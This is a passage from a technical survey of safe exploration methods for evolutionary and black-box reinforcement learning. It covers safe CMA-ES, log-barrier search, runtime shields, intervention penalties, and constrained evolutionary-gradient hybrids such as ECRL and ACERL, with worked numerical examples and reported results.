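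Each algorithm ran 20 times per setting, with 100 evaluations per run. The test problems had two variables and slightly noisy values. On the Sphere function, which has a single peak, only the best 5% of the search space was safe. On the Styblinski–Tang function, which has four peaks, the best 35% or 25% was safe.

With no limit on unsafe trials, the evolutionary algorithm that used violation avoidance was at best slightly safer than the one that ignored safety. On Styblinski–Tang with the stricter threshold and ten safe seeds around two of the peaks, both evolutionary algorithms found much better solutions than the Gaussian process methods, but made more unsafe evaluations than all of them except modified Safe-UCB. Kim and colleagues concluded that the evolutionary algorithm that ignored safety "did not perform that badly".

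With a safety budget of zero, violation avoidance did very poorly on Styblinski–Tang because its first unsafe trial came early. The two modified methods did best there, while only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB converged efficiently on Sphere. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB had an unusual advantage because the researchers calculated their Lipschitz constant from the true function. But on Styblinski–Tang, this constant reflected steep slopes at the edge of the search space, which made both methods too conservative to improve much.

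Ignoring safety worked well in large part because of the benchmark's design. The same function measured both performance and safety, so selecting for better performance also selected for safety. If a robot gains return by driving faster and closer to furniture, selecting for performance would instead favor less safe behavior. The evolutionary algorithms also started from safe seeds and made small mutations, with a standard deviation of 1% of each variable's range.

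### Safe CMA-ES

Safe CMA-ES, which Uchida and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates the Lipschitz constant during the search. It works as follows:

1. Centre the search distribution on the best safe seed. Reduce the step size until about 90% of samples should fall in the region believed safe around that seed.
2. Draw candidates. If one falls outside the safe region, move it in a straight line toward a tested safe policy until it reaches the region's edge.
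3. Test the candidates and update the search distribution as in ordinary CMA-ES.
4. Fit a Gaussian process to the last five generations and take its steepest slope as the new Lipschitz constant.
5. Around each recent safe policy, draw a ball with a radius equal to its safety margin divided by this constant. Together, the balls form the new safe region.

With the margin and Lipschitz constant from the SafeOpt example, a candidate with a weight of −0.05 would move to −0.2. Safe CMA-ES measures distances relative to its search distribution, so the region can extend farther in directions where that distribution has become wide. It also raises the Lipschitz constant after violations. If half of a generation is unsafe, the constant roughly triples and every radius shrinks to about a third.

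Uchida and colleagues tested the method on four mathematical functions, with ten safe seeds and 50 trials per setting.

| Variables | Safety rule | Unsafe evaluations | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Score no worse than the median of the search space | None in over 75% of trials | Optimised all four functions |
| 20 | Same | Some in early generations on two functions | Slower on one function, faster on another |
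| 5 and 20 | First variable at most 0 | Median of 0 on every function | Up to almost twice as many evaluations as other methods |

Ordinary CMA-ES and the versions with an augmented Lagrangian or violation avoidance kept making unsafe evaluations under the last rule. A median of zero violations still allows violations in almost half the trials. The method also does not guarantee safety, because the estimated constant may be too low.

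### Log-barrier search

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, offer a guarantee for the whole search. Their method, LB-SGD, adds a reward for staying away from the limit. For average return J_R, average cost J_C and cost budget d, it maximises

J_R + η log(d − J_C), with η > 0.

The gradient of this objective is the gradient of the return minus η/(d − J_C) times the gradient of the cost. The fraction therefore works like a Lagrange multiplier, but it rises before the cost reaches the budget d. With d = 5 and η = 1, the fraction is 0.25 at a cost of 1, 1 at a cost of 4, and 10 at a cost of 4.9.

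Each update has three steps:

1. Run the current policy several times and calculate a cautious estimate of its margin, a = d − J_C.
2. Run perturbed policies at a small fixed distance in random directions, and estimate the slopes from the differences in return and cost.
3. Move along the slope of the objective by at most a/(2|g| + √(aM)), where g is the slope of the cost in that direction and M limits how fast the slope can change.

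This maximum step limits each update to at most half of the margin. If g is 50 steps of contact per unit of weight and M is 100, the weight may move by 0.033 when the margin is 4, but by 0.009 when the margin is 1. The perturbations have a fixed length because the Gaussian noise used in the usual evolution strategy can occasionally produce a policy far outside the safe region.

With a chosen high probability, every policy that LB-SGD runs is feasible. The proof assumes that

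- the starting policy is feasible, with some margin;
- the return and cost change smoothly, with known limits on how fast they and their slopes can change;
- near the limit, there is always a direction that moves away from every constraint that is close to being broken;
- measurement noise averages to zero and rarely takes extreme values.

"Feasible" refers to the average cost, so candidate B would count as safe.

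The guarantee requires many episodes. The number needed per update grows as 1/a⁴, so halving the margin a multiplies it by 16. In the general case, the total number grows as m²/ε⁷ for m weights and a target error ε. Doubling the number of weights therefore requires 4 times as many episodes, and halving the error requires 128 times as many.

LB-SGD needs little computation, however. On a 20-variable problem, it took 2.7 seconds, compared with 1,038 seconds for LineBO, which applies SafeOpt along one line at a time. LB-SGD finds only a local optimum on problems with several peaks.

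Usmanova and colleagues also trained a policy with about 588,400 parameters to steer simulated robots past obstacles to a goal. They first trained it on an easier version of the task with a larger goal area, then switched to the harder one. LB-SGD kept the cost within budget after the switch, while an augmented Lagrangian method exceeded the budget on all three robots. LB-SGD's final policies performed slightly worse. This test used gradients from a learned model of the environment and learned value functions, so it does not show that the black-box version can train a network of that size.

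### Applying these methods to neural networks

The black-box tests of safe CMA-ES and LB-SGD used at most 20 variables. Kimiaei and Kungurtsev (2025) write in *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* that Bayesian optimisation, the family that includes SafeOpt, deteriorates rapidly beyond a few hundred variables.

For a large network, the safe region may be too small for the usual noise. A Gaussian noise vector for m weights has a length of about σ√m, which is 8.2 for the 167,000-weight humanoid policy with σ = 0.02. Keeping the noise within a safe radius of 0.1 would require a σ about 80 times smaller. Safe CMA-ES can stretch its region in harmless directions, but this requires a covariance matrix that is too large for a deep network.

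*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) handles more variables by relaxing the safety test. The method normally accepts a candidate if the upper end of the candidate's confidence interval meets the threshold, so the candidate only has to be plausibly safe. It limits the total violation over the search but does not aim to eliminate it.

A more cautious option is to search fewer parameters. The linear Swimmer controller from the C-PGPE experiments has only 16 weights, within the range safe CMA-ES has handled. For a large network, one could keep the trained weights fixed and adjust only a few numbers that scale its outputs.

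Safe CMA-ES may fail to limit the search when its safety score only records whether a collision occurred. Suppose it scores a collision as 1 and no collision as 0, and a robot whose policy has one weight has tested only weights below 0. If every score is 0, the estimated slope is 0 and the safe region has no limit, so the next candidate may cause a collision. Uchida and colleagues leave discontinuous safety functions like this one to future work. Averaging the score over random noise in the weights gives a smooth collision rate, but measuring that rate requires running the perturbed policies, including those that collide.

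Distance to the furniture is a better safety measure because it shrinks before a collision. It can still jump if a small change in weights sends the robot around the other side of a table. It also varies between episodes, whereas safe CMA-ES assumes exact measurements. One episode in which the robot happens to stay far from the furniture could make the method treat policies with similar weights as safe when they usually pass much closer.

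A randomly initialised network is rarely a safe starting point for the search. A policy trained in simulation or on an easier task may be safe, but it needs testing under the real conditions first. A network with all its output weights and biases set to zero keeps a robot in a furnished room still, which is safe, but the same network would be unsafe for a drone in flight.

### Cheaper safe exploration in 2026

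*Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach of safe CMA-ES to on/off choices, such as which sensors a controller uses. It replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted sum of functions that each equal +1 or −1. On a 10-variable problem, this cut the computing time for updates to about a hundredth. The method still needs safe seeds and exact safety measurements.

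*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents CoLSAFE-MDP, an algorithm that looks for safe positions instead of safe weight vectors. It estimates the safety of each position from a local average of nearby measurements. The time for each update stays constant as data accumulate, whereas the time for a Gaussian process update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. The robot enters a new position only if the algorithm has certified it as safe and found a safe way back.

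In a simulation with Martian terrain data, CoLSAFE-MDP took 0.79 seconds to explore, compared with 10.73 seconds for a Gaussian process method. CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations and the other method had one, but this difference is too small to show that CoLSAFE-MDP is safer. The paper also reports that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 positions and the other method 674, but the 40 × 40 map had only 1,600 cells, so the size of that advantage is unclear.

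CoLSAFE-MDP requires a finite set of positions, known movement rules, a known Lipschitz constant and a safe starting area. Its difficulty depends on the size of the map, not on the number of network weights. Such a map would help an evolved policy only if something intervened during the episode to block actions that lead outside the certified area.

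## Running each candidate behind a shield

Most of the methods for limiting unsafe trials restrict which weights the search can run. A shield instead lets the search run any weights and checks each action before it reaches the robot's wheels.

### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield from a safety specification, which defines the permitted sequences of events, and an abstraction, a simplified model that covers everything the real environment might do. They treat control as a game against the environment:

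1. Translate the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that enters an error state when a sequence breaks a rule.
2. Combine the automaton with the abstraction to get the states of the game.
3. Find the winning region, the states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
4. Allow an action only if all its possible results lie in the winning region.

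One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in during those three seconds while none flows out. The game has 602 states, and the shield took less than a second to compute.

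The robot in the furnished room must plan ahead in the same way. Suppose it is heading straight for a table and can change its speed by at most 1 centimetre per step. If it moves v centimetres in the next step and then brakes, it travels v(v + 1)/2 centimetres in all. When the table is 12 centimetres away, a speed of 4 is safe because the robot needs 10 centimetres to stop. At a speed of 5 it needs 15 centimetres, so contact becomes unavoidable several steps before it happens.

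*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to handle an unsafe action. Suppose the robot's current speed is 4, so it can choose 3, 4 or 5 next, and the network's first choice is 5.

| Method | What the shield does | Speed driven |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Removes 5 from the list before the network chooses | 3 or 4, whichever the network prefers |
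| Replacement | Substitutes a fallback action, here braking | 3 |
| Projection | Substitutes the nearest safe action | 4 |

The shield can also replace an unsafe action with a safe one chosen at random. In an evolution strategy, a fixed fallback has the advantage of adding no noise to the episode score.

### What the guarantee rests on

A shield requires no change to an evolution strategy's search, because it acts inside the episode and the ES can use the resulting return like any other score. Every candidate gets the same protection, however badly a mutation has disrupted its network.

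Gradient methods can treat the projection as part of the environment or as part of the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. For deterministic policies, the second option requires differentiating through the projection, which took 3 to 12 times as much computing time in the paper's experiments. An ES never differentiates the policy, so its update is the same either way.

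The guarantee has several conditions:

- The abstraction must include everything that can happen. If the tank's inflow reached 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could make it overflow.
- The episode must start in the winning region. A robot already moving at 6 centimetres per step, 12 centimetres from the table, cannot stop in time.
- The shield must receive correct information about the current state.
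- The shield must stay active for the whole episode.

None of these conditions involves the network's weights, so a shield can protect a network with a million weights, far more than safe CMA-ES can handle. The hard part is modelling the environment. Krasowski and colleagues note that one exact method for finding safe states becomes infeasible with more than four state variables, although approximate methods scale better. For grid worlds, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically and computes the shield once before training.

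Shields are harder to build when the specification limits the probability of an accident instead of forbidding accidents entirely. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which the limit is 0.3. Action a in one state and action c in another each belong to some safe policy, but a policy that uses both has an accident with probability 0.36. A shield that checks the two actions separately would allow this policy. To prevent this, a shield has to rule out one of the two actions, and the number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states.

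A shield may also need memory. In the water tank, whether the valve may close depends on how long ago it opened. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume in their convergence argument that the learner can observe the shield's state. An evolved network can take that state as an extra input, just as it can take the remaining cost budget.

### Plateaus behind the shield

Suppose candidate P never proposes an unsafe action, while candidate Q proposes 40 in an episode. The shield corrects all 40, and both candidates score 80. Selection therefore ranks them equally, although Q would be dangerous without the shield.

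Markgraf and colleagues call the underlying effect action aliasing, in which several unsafe actions become the same safe action and earn the same return. Suppose a shield caps each wheel's speed at 4. It changes the proposals (5, 6) and (9, 7) to (4, 4), so the score no longer depends on either proposed speed, but it changes (9, 2) to (4, 2), so the score still depends on the second wheel's speed.

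An ES may even move toward policies that rely on the shield. Suppose a robot's policy has one weight, and its return rises by 100 per unit of weight until the weight reaches 0. Above 0, the shield corrects every action and holds the return at 80. With σ = 0.1, the average return over the perturbed policies still has a slope of 50 when the centre θ is 0 and 16 when θ is 0.1. The centre keeps moving into the corrected region because this leaves fewer of its perturbed copies below 0.

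If the best policy lies outside that region, the plateau can stop the search from finding it. Suppose the return peaks at 90 when the weight is −0.2. From θ = 0.5, only about one perturbed policy in 3.5 million has a weight below 0, so the scores don't show which way to move the weight. Raising σ to 0.25 increases that share to 2.3%.

Plateaus are rarely this flat in a large network. Most weights affect the robot's actions in many positions, including those where the shield doesn't intervene, so changing a weight rarely alters only the proposed actions that the shield blocks.

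Some forms of masking avoid the plateau. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the whole action range to fit the safe range, so different proposals still lead to different actions. If steering runs from −30 to 30 degrees and only −10 to 10 is safe, a proposal of 30 becomes 10 and a proposal of 15 becomes 5. However, their version requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre, and it changes safe proposals as well as unsafe ones.

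### Charging for interventions

Subtracting a penalty for each intervention separates P from Q. At 0.5 points per intervention, P still scores 80, while Q's 40 interventions reduce its score to 80 − 0.5 × 40 = 60. The shield's log records the number of interventions, so the penalty can be calculated without a critic.

A fixed penalty per intervention doesn't reflect how unsafe the proposals were. If Q exceeds the safe speed by 1 each time and another candidate exceeds it by 3, both score 60. A common alternative is to subtract w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With w = 0.1, Q scores 80 − 4 = 76 and the other candidate scores 80 − 36 = 44, so the search now favors proposals that are closer to safe.

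Markgraf and colleagues tested this penalty on four control tasks, with seven training runs per setting. With A2C, a step-based learner with a stochastic policy, the penalty clearly improved returns on a pendulum and a quadrotor and helped slightly with managing a building's energy use. It slightly reduced returns in a navigation task where the shortest route passes close to obstacles. A larger w could also substantially reduce performance on the pendulum.

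Penalising interventions changes what the search optimises. A candidate that earns 95 with 40 interventions drops to 75 and ranks below P, although it is the better choice if the shield will always be present and interventions do no harm. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only a shielded learner without penalties found the best path. A penalty makes more sense if corrections wear out the motors, the shield's model may be wrong, or the policy will later run without a shield.

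If the designer can state an acceptable number of interventions, that number can serve as a constraint limit, with a Lagrange multiplier setting the penalty per intervention. Another option is to rank candidates by return and use intervention counts only to break ties. This never sacrifices measured return, but noisy returns rarely tie exactly.

### Repair and the Baldwin effect

Evolutionary computation has a similar technique called repair. Suppose each gene records whether to pack an item, and the weight limit is 10 kilograms. A candidate that packs items of 3, 4 and 5 kilograms is over the limit, so the algorithm removes the 3-kilogram item before scoring it. The algorithm can then write the change back to the genes, so that offspring inherit it, or use the repaired candidate only for scoring. Writing back is called Lamarckian, after the biologist who held that organisms pass on traits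 acquired during life. Orvosh and Davis reported in 1993 that writing back about 5% of repairs worked best on their two test problems.

A shield normally corrects a candidate's unsafe actions without changing its weights, like a repair operator that doesn't write the repaired solution back to the genome. If a shield corrects a robot's unsafe speed, for example, the robot's offspring still inherit the weights that produced that speed.

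Even without writing back, evolution can gradually make innate what individuals first had to learn. This is called the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated it in 1987 with networks of 20 connections, where only one of about a million settings worked. Genes could fix a connection or leave it open for the individual to set by trial and error. Individuals with more correct genes found the right setting sooner and scored higher, so correct genes spread.

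In that experiment, every failed trial during learning lowered the score. A shield corrects unsafe actions immediately and without lowering the score, so a candidate gains nothing by proposing safe actions itself. If each intervention carried a penalty, a mutation that removed any of Q's unsafe proposals would raise Q's score, provided it did not reduce Q's return elsewhere.

A repaired packing list can be written back directly because it is itself a set of genes, but a corrected action cannot, because more than one set of weights can produce it. Suppose a network computes a speed wx + b from a sensor reading x, with w = 1 and b = 0. At x = 2 it proposes 2, and the shield reduces this to 1. Setting w to 0.5 would reproduce the correction, and so would setting b to −1. At x = 4, the first change gives a speed of 2 and the second a speed of 3. Either change could worsen an action that was already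 good.

One approximation is to train the network to imitate the executed actions in all the states it visited. This requires a record of every step and usually backpropagation, but no critic. A genetic algorithm can put the retrained network into its population. An ES cannot use it so easily, because its update formula requires weights equal to θ + σε with a normally distributed ε, and this no longer holds after retraining. Safe CMA-ES avoids translating actions into weights by moving the weight vector itself.

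### What a step-based learner can store

A step-based learner can use a correction at the moment it happens. Suppose the robot proposes a speed of 5, the shield reduces it to 4, and the reward is 4. Krasowski and colleagues describe four records that the learner could store:

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5 | 4 |
| Penalty | 5 | 4 minus a charge |
| Safe action | 4 | 4 |
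| Both | 5 and 4, as separate entries | 4 minus a charge, and 4 |

Recording the safe action resembles Lamarckian repair. It assigns credit to the speed the robot actually drove, and gradient learning then adjusts the weights. An ES can include the same intervention penalties in its score, but 40 interventions then become a single deduction that doesn't identify which proposed actions caused them.

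Krasowski and colleagues compared the records on a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, averaging over five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. The penalty record led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions under both replacement and projection. Storing safe actions helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement. An ES can imitate the penalty record, though it can't assign credit to single steps.

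### Effects on training

A direct test would train the same evolution strategy with and without a fixed shield and compare returns, violations and interventions. The shielding experiments described here use step-based learners or already trained policies, so none of them makes this comparison.

For step-based learners, shields often speed up training as well as preventing accidents. In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones in a grid world, a driving task, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. In the driving task, the shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. On Seaquest, the shield prevented violations but didn't change the score. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that in a version of the game Snake, a simple learner earned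 high rewards from the start with a shield that looked 15 steps ahead.

High early rewards could also help an evolutionary search, because the scores contain little information about the rest of the task if every unshielded candidate crashes within a few steps. But the high rewards could come mostly from the shield, in which case they would not show that the network has learned anything. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that their agents stayed safe after the shield was disabled, but a candidate like Q may not.

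### Shields learned during training

Dynamic shielding does not need a model in advance. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) infer an automaton from the sequences of actions and observations recorded so far. Their algorithm merges two situations only if they have led to the same results over a long enough sequence of steps. Merging lets the shield block an action that the agent has never tried in the current situation. The shield allows actions with no evidence against them, so it cannot prevent the first accident of a new kind.

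Waga and colleagues compared the method with others on seven tasks, training 30 controllers per method on each task. On all seven, their method had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour. In a car-racing task, it had about 77% fewer such episodes than training without a shield. The table gives results for the best controllers after training.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, dynamic shield | Safe episodes, no shield | Safe episodes, dynamic shield |
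|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing | 376 | 622 | 100% | 100% |
| Taxi | −148 | −93 | 57% | 100% |
| Grid world with a second robot | 0.37 | 0.07 | 80% | 73% |
| Walking along a pavement | 0.93 | 0.67 | 93% | 89% |

Waga and colleagues suggest that in the last two tasks the shield treated some harmless actions as dangerous and blocked useful exploration. Building and using the shield also added up to about two and a half hours of run time.

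Preventing failures made episodes longer, so the same number of steps contained fewer episodes. This matters more for an ES because it gets only one score per episode. If candidates usually crash at step 20 but last all 100 steps behind a shield, a generation of 100 candidates takes 10,000 steps instead of 2,000. The extra steps may still make each score more informative.

Dynamic shielding needs no critic, so an ES could use it. The shield should stay fixed within a generation, because otherwise two candidates could score differently only because one ran behind a newer shield. Parallel workers would also have to share their recorded sequences, which loses part of the advantage of exchanging only one number per episode. The method assumes that the system is deterministic once both the agent's and the environment's actions are known, and its safety guarantee holds only in the limit of sufficient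 exploration.

### Short shield programs

A shield runs at every step of every candidate's episode, so its speed matters in a large search. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, present Aegis, which generates short shield programs. For a quadcopter with attitude angle η and angular velocity ω, the program computes a safe command

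κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

and uses it instead of the network's command whenever the two differ by more than 0.59. Compared with an earlier method based on polynomials, Aegis's shields took 2.2 times less computing time, used 3.9 times less memory and intervened 1.5 times less often on average. They corrected every unsafe command in the tests.

Such a shield creates jumps as well as plateaus. With η = 0.1 and ω = 0.2, κ is −0.306. A command of 0.28 passes unchanged, but a command of 0.29 becomes −0.306. An ES tolerates jumps in the score, but with this shield a tiny mutation can cause a large change in behaviour. Shi and colleagues chose the 0.59 threshold to reduce unnecessary interventions for a trained policy, but it might interfere much more often with the varied candidates of an early generation.

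### Evolved instincts

The closest evolutionary experiment evolved the protective component itself. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, used a genetic algorithm to evolve two networks together. The policy network learned during its lifetime through PPO, while the instinct network stayed fixed. For each action output, the agent executed

s · (policy action) + (1 − s) · (instinct action),

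where the instinct network chose s between 0 and 1. If the policy proposes moving 0.10 to the right, the instinct proposes 0.05 to the left and s is 0.2, the agent moves 0.02 to the left.

The agent had to learn to reach four goals in turn while avoiding four hazardous zones. It lost 10 points for each step in a hazardous zone, including steps taken while it was still learning. The algorithm discarded the weights learned for each goal instead of passing them on, so inheritance was not Lamarckian. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions of learning after evolution had finished. Distance scores closer to zero are better.

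| Setup | Violations | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Evolved pair, instinct switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Evolved instinct, random initial policy | 33.4 | −13.7 |
| Random initial policy alone | 75.9 | −13.3 |

The policy that evolved without an instinct was just as safe but often failed to reach the goals, so the instinct's main benefit was letting the agent learn the task without accidents. With a random policy, the instinct cut violations by more than half but still allowed 33 on average. The instinct offers no formal guarantee, unlike a shield built from a correct model.

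Switching off the instinct raised violations from 0.05 to 8.6, so the evolved policy depended on it. Grbic and Risi penalised steps in hazardous zones but not corrections by the instinct. As with Q behind a shield whose corrections are not penalised, selection did not directly favour policies that proposed safe actions by themselves.

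## Adding safety constraints to evolutionary and gradient hybrids

When whole-episode scores are too coarse, hybrid methods combine an evolving population with a gradient learner that learns from every step. The population and the learner exchange data and weights, so a constraint may have little effect if only one of them applies it.

### How evolutionary reinforcement learning works

Khadka and Tumer (2018), in *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL). It combines a genetic algorithm with DDPG, a step-based learner that trains a critic and adjusts its own policy network to raise the critic's predictions. Each generation has six steps:

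1. Run every network in the population for one or more episodes and use its average return as its fitness.
2. Store each step of those episodes in a shared replay buffer, a memory of the latest million steps.
3. Select, cross over and mutate the networks, leaving the best ones unchanged.
4. Run the learner's network with noise in its actions and store those steps too.
5. Train the critic and the learner's network on random batches from the buffer.
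6. Every 1 to 10 generations, overwrite the weakest network in the population with a copy of the learner's network.

Selection spreads the injected copy's weights if it scores well and removes the copy if it scores badly. The copy ranked among the elite 84% of the time on HalfCheetah, but selection discarded it 76% of the time on Swimmer.

The genetic algorithm alone took about 22,000 episodes to balance a double pendulum, while DDPG and the hybrid, ERL, each took fewer than 3,000. When Khadka and Tumer withheld the reward until the last step, DDPG failed completely, the genetic algorithm was unaffected, and ERL succeeded within 10,000 episodes.

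Pourchot and Sigaud's CEM-RL draws a population of networks from a normal distribution and applies gradient steps from a shared critic to half of them. It then runs all the networks and fits the new mean and variance to the top half. It has no separate learner network. The table compares a version that uses TD3, a successor of DDPG, with each of its components after a million steps.

| Task | Cross-entropy method alone | TD3 alone | CEM-RL |
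|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,940 | 9,630 | 10,725 |
| Walker2d | 928 | 3,808 | 4,711 |
| Swimmer | 351 | 63 | 75 |

Pourchot and Sigaud suspect that the critic's gradient is misleading on Swimmer. ERL scored 350 there, so the bad gradient harmed it less than it harmed CEM-RL. A critic that misjudges cost could do similar harm, and it would alter half of the population in CEM-RL but only the injected network in ERL.

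### Where a constraint can enter

| Place | Possible change | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Rank networks on return and cost | Episode totals |
| Buffer | Store the cost of each step, or keep unsafe states separately | A record of every step |
| Critic | Train on r − λc, or train a second critic for cost | Step-level learning |
| Mutation | Scale the noise by its effect in unsafe states | Recorded states and usually backpropagation |
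| Injection | Admit the learner's network only if its measured cost is within budget | Extra episodes |

Some of these changes also address problems unrelated to safety. *Evolutionary Strategy Guided Reinforcement Learning via MultiBuffer Communication* (2023) warns that a single buffer can end up with an unbalanced mix of good and bad trajectories, and gives the learner a separate buffer for its own exploration. *Rethinking Population-assisted Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a variant of ERL with several gradient learners. In a constrained problem, each learner could use a different penalty for cost.

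### When only the learner sees the cost

The simplest constrained hybrid penalises cost in the learner's reward and leaves the genetic algorithm unchanged. The genetic algorithm still selects by return, so among the six candidates in the ranking example it favours F, A and D, whose costs of 31, 12 and 6 all exceed the budget of 5. If ten networks and one learner each run an episode of the same length, the population supplies 91% of the new steps in the buffer.

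*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested this arrangement with fixed penalties from 0.00001 to 100. Large penalties usually reduced both violations and reward. On HalfCheetah with penalties of 1 or more, the violation fell quickly at first, then rose along with the reward between 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between evolution and the gradient-based learner. Selection by reward fills the buffer with experience from networks that ignore the constraint, and it discards the learner's safer networks after they are injected into the population.

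The explanation is plausible, but a critic can still learn from a buffer full of collisions that collisions are bad, because the penalty applies to every unsafe step, whichever network produced it. Such a buffer contains few examples of safe driving, however, so the critic's predictions for safe driving are less reliable. Hu and colleagues report learning curves that fit this account, but not how much of the buffer came from unsafe episodes.

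### The ECRL algorithm

To resolve the conflict, Hu and colleagues proposed evolutionary constrained reinforcement learning (ECRL), which includes cost in both selection and the critic. The gradient learner is SAC, which trains two critics and rewards some randomness in its actions. Each network in the population has its own multiplier, which starts at random between 0 and 1, while the learner's starts at 0.001.

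In each generation, ECRL does the following:

1. Run each network for an episode. Store its steps in the experience buffer, together with their costs and the network's multiplier, and store the episode's cost in a constraint buffer that holds 100 values.
2. Order the population by stochastic ranking, using the squared excess over the limit as the violation.
3. Apply crossover and mutation to all but the best few networks.
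4. Run the learner for an episode and store the same information.
5. Draw a batch of steps and train both critics toward the target
   y = r − λc + γ(min(Q₁, Q₂) − α log π),
   where λ is the multiplier stored with the step, Q₁ and Q₂ are the critics' predictions for the next state and a newly drawn action, and the last term rewards randomness.
6. Adjust the learner's network to raise the smaller of the two predictions, again with a reward for randomness.
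7. Update the learner's multiplier by the usual primal-dual rule, with step size η.
8. Replace the lowest-ranked network with a copy of the learner's. Update the multiplier for that place in the population using the average excess of 32 costs from the constraint buffer.

ECRL returns the learner's network, so stochastic ranking affects the final policy only indirectly, through the data that the population collects. Khadka and Tumer, by contrast, reported the score of the fittest network in the population.

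### Results with a torque limit

Hu and colleagues tested ECRL on five simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine. The constraint limited the average torque per motor over an episode to 0.4. They compared ECRL with methods including RCPO, IPO (an interior-point method), and ERL with and without penalties. Each method trained for a million steps, with five runs.

| Task | Methods that met the limit | ECRL's result |
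|---|---|---|
| Ant | All | Reward similar to several other methods |
| HalfCheetah | None | Lowest violation |
| Walker2d | None | Lowest violation |
| Hopper | ECRL only | Met the limit |
| Swimmer | ECRL only | Met the limit |

An ablation study compared the complete algorithm with three reduced versions. One used stochastic ranking without a penalty in the critic, another added a fixed penalty of 0.001, and the third used the multipliers and constraint buffer but selected by reward. On Hopper and Swimmer, only the complete algorithm met the limit. It also had the lowest violation on every task except Ant, where all versions had similar violations.

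The ablation supports including cost in both places, but it does not show that adapting the multipliers helps. The step size η was 0.00001. A million steps on HalfCheetah make 1,000 episodes, and if torque has the same scale as the actions, from −1 to 1, the excess over the limit is at most 0.6. With that excess, 1,000 updates would raise a multiplier by only 0.006. The population's multipliers therefore stayed close to their random starting values, which average 0.5, and the critics learned from a nearly fixed penalty.

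The same arithmetic makes some comparisons less informative. RCPO and its combination with ERL started with a multiplier of 0.001 and used the same step size. Unless they updated the multiplier far more often than once per episode, they applied almost no penalty. A fairer test would compare ECRL with stochastic ranking and a fixed penalty of 0.5.

### A successor without a gradient learner

In their follow-up on factory transport, *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the gradient learner. They trained a policy to assign incoming tasks to vehicles. The policy had to finish all tasks early while keeping the average delay below 50. The finish time and average delay were available only at the end of an episode, so a critic had little step-level information to learn from.

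ACERL is an evolution strategy that adds noise to the weights of one central policy. Each perturbed policy handles one of eight training scenarios. ACERL uses stochastic ranking to compare only policies that faced the same scenario, and updates the central policy from their ranks. It also chooses scenarios more often if earlier policies did poorly on them or if they have had few trials.

The table shows how often four methods kept the delay within the limit.

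| Method | Training scenarios | Unseen scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| ACERL | 100% | 97% |
| Same evolution strategy, ranked by finishing time alone | 93% | 93% |
| Fixed rule: earliest due date first | 86% | 73% |
| RCPO with action masking | 60% | 63% |

ACERL's handling of the constraint cannot explain most of its advantage over RCPO, because the version that ignored delay also met the limit 93% of the time. Finishing early evidently tends to reduce delays too, so selecting for performance also selected for safety, as in Kim and colleagues' benchmark.

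ACERL was less reliable when the scenarios differed more from those in training. In one test with altered task arrival times, it met the limit in 75% of cases, slightly less often than a fixed rule that sends the nearest vehicle (77%). When Hu and colleagues left one scenario out of training, ACERL's average delay was 54, above the limit.

The paper also proves a bound on the bias of the ES gradient. The proof replaces stochastic ranking with a smooth objective, which is P times the return minus (1 − P) times a penalty for violating the constraint. Here P is the probability of ignoring the constraint in a comparison. Because the objective is a fixed weighted sum, following its gradient accurately does not guarantee a feasible policy.

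### Safety-Oriented Search

Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the usual arrangement. In their Safety-Oriented Search (SOS), a gradient learner such as PPO trains on reward alone, and a short evolutionary search periodically looks for a safer version of its network. The search has five steps:

1. Keep a buffer of visited states in which the learner incurred a cost.
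2. Measure how strongly each weight affects the network's outputs in a sample of those states.
3. Make several copies of the network. Add Gaussian noise to each weight, divided by that weight's sensitivity.
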